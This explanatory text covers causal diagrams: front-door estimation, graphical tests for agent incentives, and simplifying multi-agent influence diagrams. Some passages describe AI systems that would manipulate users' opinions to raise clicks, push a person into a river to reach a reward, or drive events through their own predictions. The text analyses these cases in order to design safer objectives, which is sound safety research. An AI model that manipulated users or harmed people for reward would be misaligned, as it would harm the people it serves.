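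Part of the reply is mathematical. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) argues that many graphs more complicated than the standard front-door case can be reduced to it, so the formula applies more widely than it appears. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) points out that the three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and proves that the formula holds under weaker ones. These results are useful to someone who already trusts a graph, but they do little to address the critics' main worry, which is that the graph may leave out causal effects that exist in the world.

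Bellemare and colleagues set out to provide a convincing application of the front-door criterion, using data on 95.7 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. Riders could authorize a shared ride at a lower fare, and drivers widely believed that sharing led to smaller tips. Of the riders who booked a solo ride, 20.4% left a tip, compared with 8.7% of those who authorized sharing. But frugal people may both choose the cheaper ride and tip less, and the data don't identify who is frugal.

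The mediator is whether the rider ended up sharing the car. About 30% of those who authorized sharing rode alone, because the app found no one going the same way. Whether it finds someone depends on demand at that time and place, so the study compares rides between the same two areas in the same two-hour slot, at similar fares. With those controls alone, riders who authorize sharing are 6.3 percentage points less likely to tip. The front-door estimate is much smaller. Authorizing raises the chance of sharing by 67.7 points, and sharing lowers the probability of a tip by 1.15 points, so multiplying the two gives a reduction of about 0.8 points. Most of the 6.3-point difference therefore comes from differences between riders who choose to authorize sharing and those who don't.

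The estimate applies only to riders who authorized sharing, because no one who booked a solo ride ever shared. The fare is a bigger concern, because authorizing a shared ride changes the price, and the price could change the tip even if the rider ends up alone. That would be a directed path around the mediator. Bellemare and colleagues treat the fare as a cause of the choice and hold it fixed. They acknowledge that it might also be a consequence, but expect any resulting bias to be small, and their overall finding holds when they leave the fare out. This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the choice affects the tip only through the mediator, as the graph assumes.

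They count only two earlier published applications in the social sciences, both by Glynn and Kashin, on job training and early voting. The results came close to those of experiments, but Glynn and Kashin themselves said that the conditions did not hold.

Some further examples come from medicine. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* mentions a study whose mediator was the time from dispatch to thrombolysis, a treatment that dissolves blood clots. In *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025), surgery and anesthesia occur together so consistently that nobody can adjust for one to find the effect of the other. Although the records contain both, the paper treats one as an unrecorded common cause and applies the front-door formula to the other.

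The most promising cases look like the ride-sharing one, where something close to chance determines whether a choice takes effect. Bellemare and colleagues mention another case, closer to the job market, which is Hull's idea for measuring how a criminal record affects employment. The mediator would be a background check that sometimes misses a record and sometimes reports one that does not exist, and these errors would provide full support. The conditions would still fail if employers learned about convictions in some other way, for the same reason they fail when the employer privately learns an applicant's temperament.

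### Indirect front-door paths and the second observer

Pearl's method uses only directed paths. In games, an indirect front-door path, which contains a collider, can matter as well.

An agent's own information can never open a front-door path that contains a backward arrow. All the arrows before the first backward one point away from the decision, so the collider where the direction changes is a descendant of the decision, as are the collider's own descendants. The agent cannot observe any of these nodes before choosing, because an arrow from one of them into the decision would create a cycle. The path therefore stays blocked, whatever else the agent knows.

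Another agent may observe the collider, though. Suppose a placement agency tests applicants' temperaments for the employer and earns a fee for each person hired. The agency does not know anyone's temperament. It chooses how accurate the test will be, A, and tells the employer. The employer then sees each applicant's result, R, and decides whether to hire. One path from the agency's choice to the employer's payoff is

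A→R←T→U2

For the agency, this path is blocked at R. Making a test more accurate does not make anyone harder-working, and knowing a test's accuracy without its result gives no information about an applicant. The employer sees the result, which opens the path, because what a fail implies about temperament depends on the test's accuracy.

This example uses the employer's payoffs from the first section and assumes that half of all applicants are hard-working. If the test is always right, the employer hires only those who pass, and the agency collects fees on half the applicants. If the test is no better than a coin flip, the employer has to treat everyone alike, and hires them all because hiring has an average payoff of 0.5 and rejecting has an average payoff of -0.5. For accuracies between these two, the employer hires people who fail as long as more than a third of them are hard-working, which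 is true whenever the test is right less than two-thirds of the time. The agency therefore earns twice as much from a test that is 60% accurate as from one that is 70% accurate.

The agency's influence on its own fee runs forward, through the result and the employer's decision. The indirect path explains why the employer pays attention to the result. Without the arrow T→U2, temperament would no longer affect the employer's payoff, and the employer would have no reason to treat a pass differently from a fail. Accuracy would then stop mattering to the agency too. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, call this kind of control over someone else's information "revealing-denying".

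The second observer can also be the same agent making a later decision. An employer who buys a test and reads the result before deciding whom to hire has a reason to care about the test's accuracy, because the hiring decision can use a result that did not exist when the employer bought the test.

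## What one decision-maker can affect and needs to know

An employer gains from paying to test applicants only if hiring affects the employer's payoff and the test result helps the employer decide whom to hire. An analyst can check both conditions in the graph without knowing any payoffs.

To leave a single decision-maker, suppose that applicants have fixed habits. As before, 80% of the hard-working and 20% of the lazy go to university, whatever the employer does. Education (D1) is then a chance node, and the employer's diagram has four arrows:

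T→D1, T→U2, D1→D2, D2→U2

### Whether a decision can change a payoff

As the first section explained, only directed paths carry the effect of an intervention. A decision D can therefore change a utility U only if a directed path runs from D to U.

The hiring decision passes this test because of the arrow D2→U2. The decision to attend university failed it when the employer hired everyone for a trial period, because no directed path led from university to performance at work.

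If an agent's decision fails the test for all of the agent's utilities, every action is equally good and no observation can help the agent choose.

### Four incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives graphical tests for four incentives in a diagram with one decision. The tests rely on which observations are **requisite**, meaning that the graph does not rule them out as useful. All other observations are **ignorable**, and removing their links to the decision gives the reduced graph.

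| Incentive concerning X | What it means | When the graph allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observing X before choosing raises the best expected utility | X is not a descendant of D and is not d-separated from every utility downstream of D, given D and the other observations |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal rule, some change to X would change the decision | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to D |
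| Value of control | Choosing how X is determined, as well as choosing D, raises the best expected utility | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision's influence on X matters to the agent's utility, apart from the decision's other effects | A directed path from D to a utility passes through X |

With the payoffs from earlier sections, the employer can average 0.5 if it knows nothing about applicants, 0.9 if it sees education and 1.5 if it sees temperament. The **value of information** is therefore 0.4 for education, and another 0.6 for temperament if the employer already sees education.

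The graph alone shows that education (D1) might be useful to the employer, because the path D1←T→U2 is open when the employer does not know temperament (T). The test treats the employer's decision (D2) as known in order to block D1→D2→U2, since that path shows only that the employer can react to a degree, not that reacting would do any good. If the employer also sees temperament, T blocks D1←T→U2 and the employer can ignore the degree.

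An agent loses nothing by disregarding an ignorable observation. Given the other observations, each action has the same expected utility whatever the value of the ignorable one, so an action that is best for one value is best for all of them. (With several agents, disregarding such observations can remove some of a game's equilibria.)

An agent can have a **response incentive** for something it never sees. An employer who looks only at degrees still responds to temperament, because a lazy applicant would have been more likely to go to university, and then get the job, if they had been hard-working. The influence runs along T→D1→D2. The test uses the reduced graph because the agent can decide optimally without responding to any influence that reaches the decision only through an ignorable observation.

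The employer would also benefit from **control** over temperament or education. If it could make everyone hard-working, it would hire them all and earn 3 per applicant. The employer does not value degrees themselves, but controlling education could make them more informative. If it could send exactly the hard-working applicants to university, a degree would reveal temperament and the employer would earn 1.5 on average. Sending everyone would make degrees uninformative and reduce the best average from 0.9 to 0.5. Control therefore has to include choosing how a variable responds to its causes, not just setting it to a fixed value.

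The employer controls neither variable, since both come before the hiring decision. An agent has an **instrumental control incentive** on X only if its decision affects X and X affects its payoff. Formally, the incentive exists if, under every optimal rule, the agent's expected utility would be different if X took the value it would have had under some other action d, while everything else followed the action actually taken. An applicant who faces a fixed hiring rule can have this incentive for hiring, which lies on the path D1→D2→U1.

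### A fitness tracker

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe a program that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on physical activity, which the program cannot observe. It receives a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone. The tracker's firmware affects how accurate the step count is. The arrows are:

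activity→steps, firmware→steps, steps→distance estimate, steps→calories, distance estimate→calories, activity→fitness, calories→fitness

The four tests give these results, where "yes" means that the graph allows the incentive:

| Variable | Information | Response | Control | Instrumental control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Step count | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Firmware | yes | yes | yes | no |
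| Distance estimate | no | no | no | no |

The program can ignore the distance estimate because the step count blocks its only connection to activity. Firmware affects fitness only through the recommendation, but the step count is a collider on the path firmware→steps←activity→fitness. Since the program observes the step count, this path is open, and knowing the firmware helps the program interpret the count. Upgrading the firmware could also help by making the count more accurate. The last column contains only "no" because the calorie recommendation affects none of these four variables.

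A decision-maker can benefit from observing something without benefiting from controlling it, and vice versa. Exercise makes gym clothes dirty, so dirty clothes could give the program information about activity that the step count missed, but dirtying the clothes some other way would not make anyone fitter. If the program already has the tracker's firmware as an input, information about the tracker's designer would add nothing, but a better designer could have produced a better tracker.

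### Predicting grades

In a 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, a hypothetical university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The program's utility is the accuracy of its predictions.

High school is a requisite observation and gender is ignorable, so the graph allows a response incentive for race, through the path race→high school→predicted grade, but not for gender. Adding race as an input would not help the program, because high school already blocks the path from race to the grade.

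If the university removes high school from the inputs, the program can no longer respond to race, but information about race would now improve its predictions. That information might still leak in through another input that the designers had not realized was related to race. Removing high school also reduces accuracy, because with only gender left, the best the program can do is predict the same grade for everyone.

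**Counterfactual fairness** requires that changing a sensitive attribute such as race would not change how likely each decision is. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal rule is unfair in this sense exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Without one, some optimal rule is fair, though others may still be unfair.

A decision-maker's objective can affect what it needs to know as much as its inputs do. Everitt and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with two imagined universities, based on a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where women applied more often to competitive departments. Both universities consider an applicant's choice of department, and the path from gender to admission is the same in both. One university wants to fill each department with the right number of students, so gender has no value of information in its graph. The other wants to favor one gender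 and uses the department as a proxy, so gender can have value of information.

### Recommending posts

The other main example in *Agent Incentives* is a program that chooses posts to maximize a user's clicks. The program has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts it chooses influence the user's later opinions, and both the posts and those later opinions affect clicks.

The graph allows value of control for every variable except the decision, including the original opinions, which the program cannot change. The instrumental control test narrows the list to the influenced opinions and the clicks. The path posts→influenced opinions→clicks gives the program a possible reason to change the user's opinions. For example, if emotional users are easier to predict, the program could get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

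*The Reasons that Agents Act* ties this test to intention.

Under the definition in that 2024 paper, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through the outcome to a utility. An outcome that isn't on any such path can still be a side effect.

### Why information needs two paths

Failing the information test proves that an observation is useless. To prove that passing it means something, Everitt and colleagues showed in 2019 how to build a decision problem in which the observation is useful. They start from two paths for each requisite observation X:

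- a front-door supporting path, which is a directed path from D to a utility U;
- a back-door supporting path from X to the same U, which avoids D and is open given D and the agent's other observations.

Adding the information link to the start of the second path gives a back-door path from D, which begins D←X and continues to U. An analyst estimating an effect wants to block such paths, but an agent's observations are informative because of them.

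Without a front-door path, the employer could know an applicant's temperament but could not benefit from knowing it. Hiring would still matter if only the back-door path were missing, but an observation such as an applicant's shoe size would not help the employer decide whom to hire. Both paths must end at the same utility, because learning about a utility the agent cannot change does not help it change another.

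The construction gives each variable on these paths the value 1 or −1. For education, the paths are D2→U2 and D1←T→U2. A fair coin determines T, D1 copies T, and the payoff U2 is T × D2. An employer who sees education can match D2 to T every time and earn 1. Without seeing education, the employer earns 0 on average, whatever they choose.

A collider on the back-door path takes one more step. In the fitness example, let activity and firmware be independent coin flips, let the step count be their product, and let fitness be activity × calories. The step count alone reveals only whether activity and firmware are the same, so it does not help the program choose. But if the program also knows the firmware, it can multiply the two:

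firmware × steps = firmware × firmware × activity = activity

It can then match activity every time and get a fitness of 1 instead of an average of 0. A path with more colliders works the same way, with one product for each collider.

### What passing a test proves

All four tests are sound and complete. A test is **sound** if a graph that fails it can't produce the incentive under any probabilities and payoffs. It is **complete** if every graph that passes it produces the incentive under at least one set of probabilities and payoffs. So no test based on the graph alone can rule out more cases. A graph that passes may still produce no incentive under the actual probabilities and payoffs.

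One reason is that two directed paths can cancel, as they did for the hard-working applicant in the first section. Suppose a user clicks on an apolitical post with probability 0.5. A political post is less appealing in itself, which lowers the probability by 0.1, but it changes the user's opinions in a way that raises the probability by 0.1. Both posts get a click half the time, so the choice has no effect on clicks, although two directed paths connect them. (In work on games, such a decision is not "motivated", because no observation makes one action better than another.)

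The choice of post still affects clicks through the user's opinions. If the program showed the political post and the user's opinions stayed as they were, the probability of a click would be 0.4. The program therefore has an instrumental control incentive for opinions, even though its choice of post makes no overall difference.

Exact cancellation is a coincidence, and a small change in the numbers would end it. Everitt and colleagues cite Meek's result that if the graph leaves a path open between two variables, they are dependent under almost all probability distributions. They suggest that a similar result probably holds for incentives.

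An observation has value only if it sometimes changes the best action, so it can be worth nothing even when it is dependent on the payoff. Suppose half of applicants are hard-working, and that 60% of hard-working applicants and 40% of lazy ones go to university. Then 60% of graduates and 40% of the others are hard-working. The employer gains by hiring from any group in which more than a third are hard-working, so it should hire everyone. Knowing who has a degree is therefore worth nothing, even though education and the payoff are dependent, and small changes to the percentages would not make it useful.

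### Changing the objective so that a path no longer counts

Now suppose the political post raises the probability of a click by 20 percentage points by changing the user's opinions. It then gets clicks 60% of the time, while the apolitical post gets them 50% of the time. A program that maximizes clicks will therefore show the political post, but only because of its effect on opinions.

Everitt and colleagues propose instead rewarding the program for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The political post then scores 0.4 and the apolitical one 0.5. Changing the user's opinions no longer increases the program's reward, because no directed path to its utility passes through them. If the model's training data include clicks from users whose opinions were changed by earlier posts, some of the old incentive could return.

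Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general method. They call part of the environment "delicate" if designers find it hard to specify a reward for it and if deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. The method scores an action a by

the utility under a, with the delicate variable Z as it would have been under a default action

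This counts the effects of a on every path except those through Z. In a simulation, the designers can estimate Z by running a trusted default policy. Otherwise, they can use a rule for how Z usually changes, or hold Z at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive returns.

In a small example game, an agent wants to reach an ice cream. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so it expects to gain nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

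If the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the shorter route. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident. The agent then averaged 1.43.

The objective makes the agent indifferent to where the person is, but doesn't make it careful. With the rewards as given, pushing the person and then taking the long way also scores 1, so the agent has no reason to avoid pushing unless the extra step reduces its reward. This illustrates the main objection to the method, which is that it removes a reason to influence Z but doesn't stop the agent from doing so as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method is safe only if Z is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to harm it, and they know of no general way to prove stability.

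Their second experiment shows what happens without it. They simulated recommendation programs for ten types of user and ten types of article, with users becoming more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences and sacrificed little accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the program chose articles at random. An accurate program keeps showing people what they already like, which strengthens those tastes whether or not the program gains from it.

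The path-specific score is also hard to estimate. Over several time steps, an action can change some ordinary part of the environment that later affects both Z and the reward. The score uses this part's value under the default action to calculate Z, and its value under the actual action to calculate the reward. No experiment can produce both values in the same run. A simulation can, but the designers can rely on it only if they trust its causal model. They also have to decide which variables are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

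Another design keeps the path but never lets the agent use it for reward. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper analyzes a proposal by Stuart Armstrong for systems that answer questions about the future. Such a system might predict that a company will go bankrupt and cause the bankruptcy by frightening investors. Armstrong's proposal uses a coin flip to decide whether people read each answer, and the system is rewarded for accuracy only when nobody reads it. The system therefore cannot gain reward by influencing the world through its answers. The drawback is that people cannot use the answers that earn a reward.

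### Several decisions by one agent

The four tests assume one decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a test for value of information that covers many diagrams with several decisions. The diagrams must be **soluble**, meaning that the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can find the best rule for each without knowing the rules for earlier ones. This always holds for an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done.

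The analyst removes the link from one ignorable observation and checks the graph again, because removing one link can make other observations ignorable. This continues until no ignorable observations are left. For example, if a manager can ignore a report, the person who wrote it did not need the facts that went into it. The order of removal does not affect the final graph. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that the removed links are worthless. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that every remaining link from a chance node is valuable for some choice of probabilities and payoffs.

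One pair of supporting paths is no longer enough for the proof, because a later decision may be able to achieve the same result as an earlier one. Suppose an employer has a file that names one of an applicant's two referees, each equally likely. The employer first chooses which referee to call and later writes a report. If the payoff depended only on whether the report named the referee in the file, the employer could consult the file when writing the report and would not need it when choosing whom to call.

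The proof adds a second task that makes the earlier choice matter. Each referee's verdict is good or bad with equal probability, and the employer hears only the verdict of the referee it calls. The report must name a referee and state that referee's verdict. It earns 1 point if the verdict is correct and another point if the named referee is the one in the file.

An employer who reads the file before calling always gets 2 points. One who reads it only before writing the report calls the wrong referee half the time. After a wrong call, the employer's best option is to name the right referee and guess the verdict, which earns 1.5 points on average. The overall average is then 1.75, a quarter of a point less than with early reading. For longer sequences of decisions, the proof builds a tree of such tasks, with a pair of supporting paths for each information link along the way.

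The theorem does not cover remembering one's own past decisions. Suppose an employer assigns a worker to one of two training courses and later to one of two jobs, and its payoff depends only on whether the course and the job match. The course passes the path test as an observation for the job decision. But the employer can choose a matching course and job in advance, so it never needs to look up which course it chose.

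A record of a past decision can be valuable if the decision depended on something the agent has since forgotten. Suppose the employer learns the worker's temperament in an interview before choosing the course. When it later assigns a job, it has a record of the course but not of the interview. It earns 1 if the job suits the worker's temperament and 0 otherwise. If it sent hard workers to one course and lazy ones to the other, it can infer the temperament from the record and always earn 1. Without the record, it earns 0.5 on average. This diagram is not soluble, because the employer cannot use the record without knowing which temperament it sent to which course.

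Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) analyze a diagram of this form in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. Lee and Bareinboim (2020) published a test for insoluble diagrams that can rule out some observations as useless. Carey and colleagues prove that one of the test's conditions is necessary across a wide class of graphs, but they leave open whether the whole test is complete. Part of the difficulty is that an earlier action can pass information to a later decision, so an agent that encodes everything it needs in that action may not need the original observation. Their proof avoids this by giving the earlier decision too few possible actions to carry all that information.

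### Drawing the right graph

A test for value of information needs a graph that represents the dependences correctly. The other three tests also need every arrow to point from cause to effect, and records of what happened may not be enough to determine the arrows' directions.

Suppose a user's opinion always matches the post the program shows, and the user's clicks depend on that opinion. One graph has an arrow from the post to the opinion and another from the opinion to clicks. A second graph has arrows from the post to both the opinion and clicks, but none from the opinion to clicks. Both graphs give the same probabilities for posts, opinions and clicks under every rule the program might use. But only the first has a directed path from the post to clicks through opinions, so only the first shows the incentive to change opinions. To tell the graphs apart, someone would have to change users'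 opinions by some means other than the post and see whether their clicks changed. Everitt, Fox and colleagues likewise report in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

Reversing an arrow can also hide a response incentive. Suppose the grade predictor uses an applicant's high school, and schools are correlated with neighborhoods. A change of neighborhood can change the prediction if the neighborhood determines the school, but not if families choose a school first and then a neighborhood. The correlation could be the same in both cases.

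Leaving a variable out of the graph can hide an incentive. If the calorie recommendation affects how much the user exercises the following week, the fitness graph needs a node for later activity. That node lies on a directed path from calories to fitness, so the program can have an instrumental control incentive for it, although the original graph showed no such incentive for activity.

Even with the right graph, the tests describe only optimal rules, which a trained program may not have learned, and they do not show how strong an incentive is. Designers know some of the arrows because they choose the program's inputs and objective. They do not choose how posts affect opinions or how opinions affect clicks, but they need to know both to tell whether the program can do better on its objective by changing what its users believe.

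## How another player's decision passes on or stops influence

With a single decision-maker, everything between the choice and the payoff follows a fixed probability table. In the full job market, however, the path D1→D2→U1 runs from the applicant's university decision through the employer's hiring decision to the applicant's payoff. A degree helps the applicant along this path only if the employer treats graduates differently from non-graduates.

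If the employer hires a share g of graduates and a share n of everyone else, the path adds 5 × (g − n) to the applicant's expected payoff, where 5 is the value of a job. This amount is 1 in the equilibrium described in the first section. The game also has an equilibrium in which nobody goes to university and the employer hires everyone, with or without a degree. The graph still contains the path, but the path adds nothing because g equals n.

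### Blocked paths and cut arrows

When another agent's decision rule ignores an observation, the arrow from that observation into the decision is **cut**. A cut arrow differs from a blocked path, because blocking depends on what someone knows. An analyst who already knows that an applicant got the job learns nothing more along D1→D2→U1 by hearing about the degree. The path is therefore blocked for this analyst, even though the degree may have got the applicant the job.

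Whether an arrow into another player's decision is cut depends on the rule that player uses. If the employer hires everyone, a degree changes nothing along the path through the hiring decision, whatever the analyst knows. Learning a collider's value can open a path that was blocked there, but it can't restore a cut arrow, which requires a new rule.

A program that looks for influence in a game has to check that the known variables leave a path open and that the other players who decide along it could have a reason to prefer one action to another. Antos and Pfeffer's algorithm accepts a path only if both conditions hold. If a player has no reason to prefer one action to another, the algorithm replaces that player's decision with a random choice and deletes the arrows into it.

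As long as the employer's rule stays fixed, the applicant can treat the employer as part of the environment. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, prove that an agent facing fixed rules can work out an exact best response using only a summary of how those rules affect its own surroundings. A waiter, for example, may need to know how long the cook will take but not how the cook prepares the food.

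Hammond and colleagues, however, distinguish interventions made after the players have chosen their rules from those made before, when the players can still adapt. Suppose nobody goes to university, the employer hires everyone, and a new scholarship is worth 2 to hard-working students, who now gain 1 by going. If the employer has already fixed its rule, the arrow D1→D2 stays cut. If the employer can still choose, hiring everyone is no longer an equilibrium rule. Under that rule, only hard workers would go to university, so everyone without a degree would be lazy and the employer would do better to reject them.

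### When a player can ignore an observation

An analyst who has only the graph does not know which rule the employer will use, but can sometimes show that the employer would lose nothing by ignoring an observation. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, gave a test for this in a manuscript that they wrote in 2002 and MIT issued six years later. They call a set of observations X **ignorable** at a decision D if some best rule at D ignores X, whatever the probabilities and payoffs, and whatever rules the players use elsewhere. Their theorem says that X is ignorable at D exactly when

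X is d-separated from the agent's utilities downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations at D.

The condition has the same form as the previous section's test for a single decision-maker. In a game, though, paths can run through other players' decisions, so the test must allow for those players responding to anything they observe. *A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games* (2017) uses the same kind of condition to identify "superfluous" information in games.

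In the job market, whether the employer can ignore education depends on who knows the applicant's temperament. The path that matters is D1←T→U2.

In the original game, only the applicant knows T. The path is open, as it was for the single employer in the previous section, so the employer cannot ignore education. (D2 or a collider at U1 blocks every other path from D1 to U2.)

If the employer sees temperament directly, the graph gains the arrow T→D2, and T blocks D1←T→U2 as in the previous section. In the full game, the new arrow also creates the path D1→D2←T→U2. D2 is a collider on this path, so treating it as known opens that junction, but T also lies on the path and blocks it, so the employer can ignore education.

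Finally, suppose that neither player knows the applicant's temperament. The arrow T→D1 disappears, and so does the path D1←T→U2. Applicants who don't know their own temperament cannot reveal it by their choice, so the employer can again ignore education and does best by hiring everyone.

The path D1→D2→U1 is present in all three graphs. In the last two, an employer who ignores education stops influence along it, and going to university then only lowers the applicant's payoff. So to find out whether a degree can help the applicant get a job, the analyst has to examine a path that ends at the employer's payoff.

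### Removing links safely

A decision rule has an entry for every combination of observed values, so deleting information links can make a game much easier to solve. Milch and Koller call the resulting graph a **safe reduction** if, for all probabilities and payoffs, every Nash equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original.

A careless deletion can break this condition, because players in the smaller game have fewer strategies to switch to. In the scholarship example, an employer who could not see degrees would hire everyone. With the link D1→D2 restored, the employer would switch to rejecting people without degrees. Hiring everyone is therefore part of an equilibrium in the smaller game but not in the original.

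The simplest safe method is **edge removal**, which repeatedly deletes ignorable links, as the previous section described for one agent. Milch and Koller prove that it is also safe in games where the players remember enough, a condition explained below. But it can leave in links that the analyst could safely delete.

In one example, a film star is afraid of robots, and one of the star's fans is a robot. Each chooses one of two restaurants at the same time. The robot wants to eat where the star eats, and the star wants to avoid the robot. Both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign, though neither cares about signs.

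Whichever sign is prettier, the robot would catch a predictable star and the star would avoid a predictable robot. In the only equilibrium, each picks a restaurant at random with equal probability, so neither needs the sign. Edge removal still deletes no edges. The path sign→robot's choice→star's utility is open because the robot might use the sign and the star doesn't see where the robot is going. The test therefore doesn't establish that the star can ignore the sign, and the same reasoning applies to the robot.

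**Edge addition** works in the other direction:

1. Delete every information link in the game.
2. At one decision, put back all the observations that the original game allowed.
3. Delete the ones that are now ignorable, and keep the rest.
4. Repeat for the other decisions until a full round adds nothing.

Suppose the analyst has removed both links and now lets only the star see the sign. The robot can't respond to the sign, so no path connects the sign to the star's utility, and the star can ignore it. The same is true if the analyst lets only the robot see the sign. Both links therefore remain removed, and the smaller game has the same equilibrium as the original.

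### The road-building game

A larger example shows how much work this can save. A road is being built from north to south through empty land, with pairs of plots facing each other across it. When the road reaches a pair, the owner of each plot builds a factory, a shopping mall or houses. An owner's payoff depends on that choice, on what stands to the north, to the south and across the road, and on what the land suits, which only that owner knows. Owners can see everything already built to the north, but not what the owner across the road is about to build.

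An owner in row k sees 2(k − 1) buildings and the suitability of the plot. Each has three possible values, so the owner's rule needs 3^(2k−1) lines. That is 243 in the third row and more than a billion in the tenth.

Edge removal again deletes no edges, because owners on opposite sides of the road see the same buildings and want to predict each other's choices. Neither can ignore a building that the other might take into account.

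Edge addition starts with no links and works down the road, taking the western plot first in each row. It restores every owner's link to the suitability of their own plot. The western owner in row 2 also regains a link to the building directly to the north, which affects that owner's payoff. The eastern owner in row 2 then regains links to both buildings in row 1, one because it is next door and the other because it helps predict what the western owner will do. In the second round, the western owners regain a link to the building diagonally to the north for the same reason. The third round adds no links.

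Each owner is left with at most three observations: the suitability of the plot and the two buildings in the row above. These have at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations, or information sets, however long the road is. An existing method can then solve the whole game in time proportional to the number of owners.

The analyst has to test the missing observations together, because testing them one at a time would keep links that an owner does not need. For example, the western owner in row 3 can ignore the building two rows up if they can also see the one directly to the north, but not if the building two rows up is their only information.

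The two methods can produce different graphs only when some decisions depend on each other's rules in a loop, as the star's and the robot's do. The decisions of a single agent who remembers everything don't form such a loop, so edge addition has no advantage for that agent.

### The forgetful film star

Edge addition checks one decision at a time, so it can fail when a player forgets. Suppose the robot-phobic star chooses a restaurant again a week later. The star still mainly wants to avoid the robot on the first night, but also gets some utility from choosing the same restaurant both times. By the second night, the star has forgotten the first choice. On both nights, the star knows which restaurant sponsored this year's winning youth baseball team, but the robot does not. Each restaurant is equally likely to be the sponsor.

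Edge addition starts without either link from the sponsor to the star's two decisions. Knowing the sponsor at only one decision doesn't help the star, so neither link is added. In the smaller game's only equilibrium, the star picks a restaurant at random each night and visits the same one twice only half the time. In the original game, the star could go to the sponsor's restaurant both nights. The star would then always be consistent, and the robot still could not predict the first choice. The smaller game's equilibrium is therefore not an equilibrium of the original, so the reduction is unsafe.

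Milch and Koller rule out such cases by requiring **sufficient recall**, which means that the best rules for one agent's decisions must not depend on each other in a loop. An agent who remembers every earlier observation and choice always meets this condition. The forgetful star does not, because the best rule for each night depends on the rule for the other night.

With sufficient recall, an agent can work backward from its last decision, choosing the best rule at each one. Edge addition ensures that some best rule at each decision doesn't need the missing links. So if the agent could gain by deviating in the original game, it could gain as much by a deviation that uses only the remaining links. That deviation would also be possible in the smaller game, which contradicts the assumption that the agent has no profitable deviation there, so the reduction must be safe.

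*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes a coin-matching game in which Bob submits heads or tails in advance and has to confirm it on the day, but forgets what he submitted. He loses if the two moves differ. If he randomizes separately each time, his moves sometimes differ, and if he doesn't randomize, his opponent can predict him. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which players randomize independently at each decision.

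Fox and colleagues restore an equilibrium by letting a player randomize once, at the start, over complete plans. Bob can then choose between "heads both times" and "tails both times". The forgetful star could choose one restaurant for both nights the same way, and would no longer need to know who sponsored the baseball team.

### Equilibria that disappear

A safe reduction has no false equilibria, but it can miss some real ones. Milch and Koller raise this objection themselves, using an example in which the star no longer minds robots and just wants the best food. The robot knows which restaurant has better food but cares only about eating where the star eats. The star doesn't know which food is better but sees where the robot goes before choosing. Both still see the signs.

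In the equilibrium that is best for both, the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows, so the star always gets the better meal and the robot always gets company.

Edge removal destroys this equilibrium. Food quality affects the star's utility but not the robot's, and once the robot's choice is known, no open path connects food quality to the robot's utility. The algorithm therefore deletes the link from food quality to the robot's choice. The robot's choice then contains no information about the food, so the star can ignore both the robot and the sign. On the next round, the robot can ignore the sign too. If each restaurant is equally likely to be the better one, the star gets the better meal only half the time.

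The definition of "ignorable" allows this because it depends only on the robot's payoff, with the star's rule held fixed. If the star always follows, the robot gets company wherever it goes, so choosing at random is just as good for the robot as choosing the better restaurant. But if the robot chose at random, the star would have no reason to follow it. The definition of a safe reduction doesn't prevent the loss either, since it requires every equilibrium of the smaller game to exist in the original, but not the reverse.

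The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose a referee knows the applicant's temperament and gets a fee whenever the employer follows the referee's advice. With the payoffs used earlier, an employer who follows an honest referee's advice earns an average of 1.5 per applicant. Temperament can affect the referee's fee only through the advice, so edge removal deletes the link from temperament to the advice. The employer then hires everyone and earns an average of 0.5 per applicant.

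Antos and Pfeffer's example of a simplified game has this problem. One player guesses whether a card is high, medium or low, and wins $10 for being right. A second player sees the card and makes a guess that the first player can see, winning $10 if the two guesses match. If the second player names the true card and the first copies, both win every time. Their algorithm deletes the second player's view of the card and the first player's view of the second player's guess. This reduces a game tree with 27 endpoints to two trees with nine each, but the first player now has to guess without any information about the card.

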